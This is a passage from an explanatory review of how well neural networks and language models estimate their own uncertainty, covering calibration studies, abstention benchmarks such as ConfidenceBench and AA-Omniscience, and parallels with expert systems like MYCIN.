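| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On undistorted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling had brought the calibration error of all of Guo's networks below 1%. It still helped on distorted images, but much less. In a separate test on predicting ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input data, and temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensembles did best on most tests but took about ten times as much computation, although five networks gave most of the benefit.

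Even ensembles did poorly on inputs from classes they had not been trained on. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mix of DNA from those classes and 60 others. Of the predictions the best method made with at least 90% confidence, less than 65% were correct.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Later studies revised the claim that accurate networks are overconfident. They also supported the broader conclusion that it is easier to repair a network's calibration on familiar data than to make it recognise unfamiliar data.

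In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that some newer designs were more accurate and better calibrated than those Guo's team had studied. The newer designs' calibration also worsened more slowly under distribution shift. The researchers warn that the calibration measure can be misleading, because changing the number of groups into which predictions are sorted by confidence can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration.

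*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some leading image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Temperature scaling fixed this too, cutting the calibration error of one network, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) still described it as the simplest and most effective repair after training.

Temperature scaling could worsen calibration when images were severely distorted. Distortion usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which partly offset the newer networks' underconfidence. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, and at the two strongest levels of distortion it raised the calibration error of the network EVA by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. When Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks on pictures of skin lesions, calibration got worse as distortion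 reduced accuracy, as it had in older networks. Good calibration on web photographs is therefore weak evidence that a medical system will be well calibrated.

For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. They confirmed that ensembles help, and found that they worked best when each member started from a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data. In late 2026, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* tested a new training method for the same problem on distorted CIFAR pictures.

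Progress on detecting pictures from new classes has been slower. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with detection methods based on the networks' scores. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, the methods also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the pictures they should have rejected. Many familiar pictures scored like unfamiliar ones because they contained objects from several known classes and no single label scored clearly highest.

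Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods cannot solve the problem of detecting images that fit none of the listed labels, because these methods measure doubt about which listed label is right. More training pictures of cats and dogs reduce that doubt without teaching the network anything about airplanes. In one test, a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detecting other things as its training set grew.

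A network needs training examples to learn a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but often failed with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Szolovits had seen the same difficulty with adding "other" to a list of diseases.

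Bishop's approach also lacks one of the figures it needs. Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood ratio, which here compares how common an input is among novel things with how common it is among familiar ones, and the training data supply only the second figure. Li and colleagues found that making a model of the familiar data less accurate could even improve its detection of novel pictures. Novelty detection can still be useful for an oil pipeline, which has a narrower range of normal conditions than a collection of photographs. But a method that works in one setting may fail in another. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods and found that none was best on every collection.

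Larger networks have helped, but slowly. Li and colleagues estimated that on a hard test, even a very large network trained on internet-scale data had an error of more than 5% that no method using its internal features could remove. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors based on CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, on industrial pictures of almonds. CLIP did poorly both at sorting images into the listed classes and at detecting other objects.

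ImageNet's validation set, which researchers had long used as their standard sample of familiar images, itself contained pictures of objects outside the dataset's listed categories. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collected 655 of these pictures, and even the best of 21 detectors separated them very poorly from the rest.

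## How language models signal uncertainty, and how well

A language model ends in the same softmax formula as an image classifier, but its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network assigns each of many thousands of tokens a probability of coming next. A program picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next token.

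Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% after the words "The capital of Australia is". It may give 10% to "Sydney", because people often make that mistake, and the rest to words such as "a" or "located", which could also continue the sentence truthfully. The 70% is therefore not the model's chance of being right. To estimate that chance, researchers use the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers, a confidence level that the model writes in its output, or the activity inside the network.

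### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions, where the researcher reads the probability of each letter from A to D. They take almost no extra computation, because the network produces them anyway. But users of commercial models often cannot see them, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, gave well-calibrated probabilities when answering questions. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". By contrast, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions were in the right format.

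Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model is 90% likely to name Canberra as Australia's capital but divides that equally among three phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of only 30%. Length also lowers an answer's probability. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of only 36% as a whole.

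Kadavath's team avoided this problem by having the model propose an answer and then asking it whether that answer was true, which turns an open question into a true-or-false one. They read the probability of the token for "true", which they called P(True). The method gave encouraging results on a wide range of tasks.

The 2022 result does not fully hold for the assistants people now use, because their later training usually makes token probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base models with the assistants built from them on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For Llama 3.1 70B, the calibration error was 5.7% in the base model and 10.9% in the assistant.

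### Agreement between repeated samples

Language models generate text by a process that picks tokens partly at random, so a user can gauge uncertainty by asking the same question 20 times and counting the matching answers. If 14 name Canberra, the agreement is 70%. This method needs no access to the model's probabilities, and it works on open questions if someone can tell which answers mean the same thing. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one.

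Generating 20 answers takes about 20 times as much computation as generating one. Agreement among them does not show that an answer is correct, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Correct answers can also differ. A request to name any Australian city, for example, should produce several.

Researchers who have the correct answers can measure how often the model succeeds, which is more useful than measuring how often its answers agree. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. On many problems, the model was right every time or wrong every time. An ordinary user sees only that the answers agree, and cannot tell whether the model always solves the problem or always makes the same error.

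### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model, so it has become the usual way to compare commercial models.

The weakness of stated confidence is that the model produces "90%" in the same way as any other text. Nothing makes the number match the token probabilities or how often the model would give the same answer if asked again. Wang and colleagues asked three small open models for their confidence, and fewer than 5% of the responses gave a figure below 50%. The figures clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

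Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared several signals on the same MMLU questions. They measured the confidence that each assistant attached to all four options, not only to the one it would have chosen. The calibration errors for the larger model in each of three families were:

| Model | Token probabilities | P(True) | Written percentage | Written phrase, from "very low" to "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
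| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 11.3% | 41.4% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.7% | 19.4% | 67.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.5% | 31.8% | 67.7% | 45.6% |

This is a demanding test for written confidence because three of every four options are wrong. A model that gives every option 90% has a calibration error of 65 points. Token probabilities have a built-in advantage because they can't total more than 100% across the four letters. Earlier work by Katherine Tian and colleagues found that written confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in assistants, so which of the two is better depends on the test.

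The same team found that models express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each of six models identical answers, either as part of its own reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own, confidence stated as a percentage averaged 18 points higher, and confidence stated in words averaged 27 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. Who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct, so when the two presentations produce different confidence levels, at least one must be wrong. Presenting the answer as the user's improved the models' calibration without retraining.

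### Activity inside the network

The network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, between reading a question and choosing a token. A researcher can record these while a model answers questions with known answers, then train a small classifier to predict from them whether an answer is right. The classifier takes little computation to run, but building it requires labelled examples and access to the activations, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders.

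In related work, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing any answer. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". The predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for a mathematics problem. On new kinds of task, the predictions were still informative but poorly calibrated. A trained signal like this can therefore suffer from distribution shift, just like the classifier it is meant to check.

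In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features represented being unable to answer and was active by default when a user asked a question. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activated other features, which suppressed the default ones and let the model answer. By changing these features directly, the researchers could make the model respond as if it had information it lacked, or lacked information it had.

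The mechanism seems to respond to how familiar a name is, which is an imperfect guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. In one case, the model gave a false answer when asked to name a paper by an author. The researchers found some evidence that the author's name was familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not correctly name a paper. They were unsure whether the features reflect any deeper awareness of what the model knows. They also chose examples on which their method worked, and it failed to explain many others.

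### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, tests the written confidence of 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are private, so that they do not end up in training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom
- calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option
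- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each question has four options, and the model must give a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers explain in the prompt that 25 means a random guess. If a model refuses to answer, they record a random letter and a confidence of 25%. They ask every model all the questions three times.

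Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

The two best models scored 0.103, and a single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875. The last column below gives accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score each would have received by stating its own overall accuracy on every question.

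| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
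| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

A system can score worse than guessing and still know more than the guesser. Someone who answers half of the questions correctly and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. The guesser scores better only because it is easy to predict that a random choice among four options will usually be wrong.

The last column is a fairer comparison, although no model could know its overall accuracy in advance. By this standard, varying confidence between questions helped Claude Opus 4.1 somewhat but did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better by stating 55% every time, since nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether it was right.

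The column also shows a difference between the two leaders, which have the same Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, but Claude Opus 4.6 gained twice as much from its confidence figures. The volunteer was right less often than either model but gained the most from giving confidence figures.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested, but they were right considerably more often than that. Some of these questions were evidently easier to guess than the researchers intended. Many of the refusals occurred because models declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books, not because they were uncertain.

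The test used 200 questions and one volunteer, so it cannot show that the best models are as well calibrated as people in general. Nobody outside the team can check the questions, and multiple-choice results may not hold for long written answers. Developers have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 series. But a newer model isn't always better calibrated, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models in the test, show.

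### AA-Omniscience

A user may care more about whether a model answers at all than about the probability it states. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, because declining was better than being wrong.

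Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partial answers and declined questions score zero. With these scores, Chow's rule is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

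Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the share of incorrect answers among the questions that the model did not get right. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for that model, which means that when it failed to give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining. The figure is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that were false.

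At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | just above 0 |
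| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | about −10 |

A year later the scores were much higher. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, answering 79% of the questions correctly, with a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or about 57% of the 21% it did not get right (12 / 21).

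Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had a hallucination rate of only 4%. Its net score was no higher than 64, the lowest of the top three scores, which all belonged to versions of Fable 5.2. Since Carbon gave so few wrong answers, it got at most about two-thirds of the questions right. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with Fable's 12%.

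The questions changed between the two sets of results. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones and corrected others. The company warns against comparing scores directly across versions. But most models score lower on the new set, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the rise from 4.8 to 67.

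### Knowing more, estimating better and declining in time

A model can improve its score on these tests by knowing more, by stating more accurate probabilities or by declining to answer when it should, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. Claude Fable 5.2's lead on AA-Omniscience comes mainly from knowledge. A model that gets 79% of the questions right can get at most 21% wrong, so it can score well even if it often guesses on the rest.

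AA-Omniscience does not collect probabilities, so it does not measure calibration directly. A model might estimate its chances of being right very well and still answer too often because its threshold for answering is too low. ConfidenceBench does measure probabilities, but it gives no credit for declining to answer.

If errors do more harm than the test assumes, the ranking can change. Suppose a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. Fable 5.2 would then score 79 − (10 × 12), or −41. If Gemini 4 Carbon got 60% of the questions right, it would get about 1.6% wrong and score 60 − 16, or 44. Someone using a model to suggest ideas might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, while a hospital pharmacy might prefer Carbon. A very low hallucination rate is not enough on its own, however, because a model can reach one by declining to answer most questions. The third-lowest rate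 on the leaderboard, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured declining and calibration separately. They gave 14 models 3,000 questions that the models should have had little or no basis for answering. Some were about invented people and places, some about events after the model's training data ended, and some about very obscure facts. Others asked for a detail that the researchers had blacked out of a document. For four of the models, the results were:

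| Model | Declined or gave a qualified answer | Gave an unqualified wrong answer | Calibration error on unqualified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 42% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 37% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer most often, but when it answered, its confidence was much less reliable than Claude 5 Sonnet's. GPT-5.4-mini rarely declined, yet its calibration error was the second lowest of the 14 models. Şenol and colleagues found no reliable relation between how often a model declined and how well calibrated it was, although 14 models are too few to rule one out. Half of the questions had no answer that a model could get right, so the last column mostly reflects how confident the models were in false answers.

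The models' skill at declining to answer also varied with the type of question. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented names but eleventh on blacked-out documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on the names and first on the documents. Recognising that a name is unfamiliar and noticing that a document lacks a detail are apparently different abilities.

A model that correctly declines to answer can still report a misleading confidence figure. Şenol and colleagues told the models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no answer, and the models did so for between 7% and 80% of declined answers, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave figures such as 95% or 98%, which probably expressed confidence that declining was the right choice. A program that sorted replies by stated confidence would rank these "I don't know" replies among the most reliable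 answers.

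## Which expert-system failures recur in language models

Language models make several mistakes that resemble those of expert systems, but the causes can differ. A fix from the 1980s is likely to work again only if the cause is the same.

### Confidence numbers without a fixed meaning

MYCIN's certainty factors mixed several meanings, and most of the factors were near 0.8 or 0.2. Language models' stated confidence also clusters on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

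No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible confidence ratings, and each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers it gave that rating were right.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. If 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, a model that would give 90 on the usual scale should now give

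60 + (0.9 × 40) = 96

The models did not adjust this way. Their confidence ratings bunched even more tightly near the top and became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2's score for this separation, where 1 is ideal, fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of its ratings were multiples of five, although only a fifth of the permitted numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, 18% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings fell well outside the permitted range. Every model did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one, but GPT-5.2's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.95.

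A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompts that asked for a "probability" with prompts that asked for "confidence", on several scales. Stated confidence varied considerably between prompts, though less in larger models. Models also differ in how much more confident they are in an answer when it is presented as their own. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, presenting an answer this way raised Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence by less than 2 percentage points and Qwen3 30B's by 35.

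The symptom is the same as in MYCIN, but the cause is different. MYCIN's team never settled what a certainty factor measured, so nobody could show that a particular one was wrong. The probability that an answer is right has a definite meaning, so Dai and Wang could count Gemini's correct answers and show that its 100 was too high. A developer could correct the figure by treating 100 as 79%, although this might fail with a different prompt, scale or type of question.

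### Probabilities that contradict each other

The geologist in the earlier PROSPECTOR example put the chance of a mineral deposit at 20%, but the geologist's other numbers implied 31%. Language models can contradict themselves in the same way. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave related events probabilities that broke the rules of probability, and its errors resembled people's.

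Some newer models pass the simplest checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 met this requirement almost perfectly. In the paper's own test, a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered 480 pairs of questions, each asking whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The sums of the probabilities it wrote in its answers missed 100% by an average of 12 points. The sums of its token probabilities missed by 29 points, and in 196 pairs the token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation.

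Another rule is that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested this on 50 items. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never broke the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. All five models did worse on questions where a probability should move steadily in one direction as a cause gets stronger, getting the order wrong in 28–33% of comparisons.

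Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models for the kind of contradiction found in the geologist's numbers. In one problem, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model sees how often each has been right before. In separate sessions, it must give the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful or if it is careless. The correct answers fit together:

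(0.258 × 0.114) + (0.742 × 0.374) = 0.307

Suppose a newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and a plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is not. The plant's overall chance of closing is then 30.7%. A model's own probability estimates should be consistent in the same way, even if they are wrong.

On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of what their other answers implied. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap was equivalent to about 9 points at a probability near 50%. Answers from Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro remained inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging over several wordings would not solve the problem. Longer reasoning did not help either. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used almost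 17,000.

Potash also found that when a model's answers badly contradicted each other, its direct answer was typically two to five times as far from the truth as when they agreed. A user can therefore check for contradictions to see whether an answer is likely to be less accurate, without knowing the right answer.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the money an opponent could make from it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and it is possible against a forecaster only if their probabilities contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a share's return the next day would fall within various ranges. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either one. At those prices, an opponent could buy the two separate bets for 0.7833,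 sell the combined bet for 0.8167, and keep the difference whatever the share did.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by 150% is perfectly consistent.

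Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B point to the cause. Andrews and Sarkar had asked each of the 14 questions about a share in a separate session. When they put all 14 in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. When they added an irrelevant remark to the separate questions, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, the guaranteed profit could increase up to tenfold.

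Contradictions arise here by the same mechanism as in PROSPECTOR. The geologist and the language model both answer related questions one at a time, and nothing makes the answers come from a single joint distribution. A belief network prevents contradictions by calculating every answer from one distribution. Language models have no such guarantee, but the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 show that a model can come close to consistency without one.

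### Copies counted as confirmation

MYCIN's formula would treat three news reports about Chernobyl as independent evidence even if all three came from the same telephone interview. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) recreated this situation for language models with 80 false claims about invented people. The models had no information about these people and accepted almost none of the claims without a news report. The researchers then showed the models reports from invented news outlets and asked whether each claim was true.

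| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are reprints of one story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of false claims each model accepted. The two smaller models were much more likely to accept a claim after seeing copies of the same report, and the note about reprints made no significant difference to them. Both accepted claims less often after ten copies than after three, so they were not adding up evidence as MYCIN did. Llama 3.2 seemed to respond to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet.

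Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but overcorrected, accepting 0% of the claims. It had accepted 64% after a single report, and reprinting a report does not make the original less credible, so the note should have brought acceptance back to around 64%. Not all models trust copies too much. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than their response to a single message would predict.

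An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this with problems in which two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt explained how the reports depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. When a source's three reports agree, they are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, and one if they are exact copies.

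Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly. When the errors were independent, this made their answers worse, because they ignored useful evidence they had previously weighed almost perfectly. The instruction also hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 in that case, but it helped when the reports were exact copies. The damping factor that MYCIN's developers considered would have had the same drawback.

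### Models that make the same mistakes

People also count evidence twice when they treat several answers from language models as independent votes. The simplest example is asking one model the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions with four options. At least 40 of the model's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong.

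Asking different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6.

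The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of similar ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous.

A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best of them got 90.5% alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

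Choosing models from different developers makes their errors somewhat less alike, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

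If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 4%. An error correlation of 0.36 raises this share to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 still leaves it at 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge claims. With one method, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. More accurate models would help more, because they reduce both the overlap expected from independent errors and the extra overlap caused by correlation.

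Better models may also share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These were older models, and the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

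Counting votes repeats MYCIN's mistake exactly, because the count doesn't record why the voters agree. The parallel is weaker when a model reads the reports itself. Copies of a report can mislead smaller models, but a language model can use a sentence about where the reports came from, which is information MYCIN's rules could not represent.

### Thresholds that do not govern action

In 1976, MYCIN's developers argued about whether several findings with small certainty factors should together pass the 0.2 cutoff. Developers of language models sometimes put a threshold in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

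Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such instructions when answering short factual questions. The test covered 12 checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of training, from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Under the stated rule, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned the threshold, such as 0.75. A model therefore gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above the threshold.

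Moon tried this rule with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". For comparison, a separate program applied the threshold to each model's P(True), the probability that the model gave to its own answer being true. Moon had first adjusted these probabilities to match how often the answers were right. The average shares of questions that the models declined were:

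| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Threshold in the prompt, with the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Threshold applied by a separate program | – | 54% | 83% | 96% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line offering a way to decline raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. The models were mostly responding to the offer of a way to decline, though the 91% alone could make them look careful.

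Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But it did not rise without the line either, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions. Moon also told the 12 checkpoints the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. This suggests that poor estimates of their own accuracy were not the only problem.

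Larger models may do better. In a test by Adam Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose.

This failure differs from MYCIN's. MYCIN compared every certainty factor with 0.2 and acted on the result, so its threshold worked as written. Its weakness was in the certainty factors themselves, some of which Victor Yu had chosen to fit the cutoff. In Moon's models, the confidence signal was informative, but a threshold in the prompt had little effect on their behavior.

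Moon's separate program in effect restored MYCIN's arrangement, in which code compares a number with a cutoff. The program controlled how often the models answered, but it still needed good probabilities. When Moon worked out an adjustment to the probabilities on one set of questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than if it had declined every question.

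### Answering outside one's competence

MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic for cholera, without warning that this advice was incomplete. Language models can also answer confidently when they should point out that something is missing.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether language models decline to answer questions they cannot answer reliably. Its 20 sets of questions include some with no known answer, some that rest on a false assumption, and some that leave out a necessary detail. Across the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at declining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where models get the most reasoning practice. A likely explanation is that practice problems nearly always have an answer, so models are rarely rewarded for declining. A carefully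 written prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

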